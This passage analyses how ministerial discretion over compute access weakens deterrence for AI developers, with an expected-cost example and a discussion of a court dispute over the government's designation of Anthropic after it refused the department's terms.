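Discretion weakens deterrence if a state uses it to change the terms whenever it likes, because the threat of losing access works only if complying makes that loss less likely. Suppose future access is worth $90 million to a developer, and it would have a 50 per cent chance of losing that access if it broke a condition. If compliance fully protected its access, a breach would cost it $45 million on average. But if it also had a 30 per cent chance of losing access while complying, because a minister might change the rules or take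 a dislike to its founder, a breach would add only 20 percentage points to the risk, and the expected cost of the breach would fall to $18 million.

Lin saw something close to this in the Anthropic case. The government told the court it feared Anthropic might secretly alter its models regardless of its contract. Lin took this as a concession that accepting the department's terms wouldn't have spared the company the measures. If that is right, Hegseth's deadline gave Anthropic little reason to agree. Trade associations told the court that their members, who sell to the government, feared similar treatment without any findings or process. The appeals court's majority saw the designation as a reasonable response to Anthropic's refusal. On that view, other companies could more easily predict when they would face similar treatment.

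A compute programme can limit the problem by applying new conditions only to new allocations. It can also confirm in writing after each audit that a developer has met its existing conditions, so a later minister who wants to exclude the company has to explain what changed.
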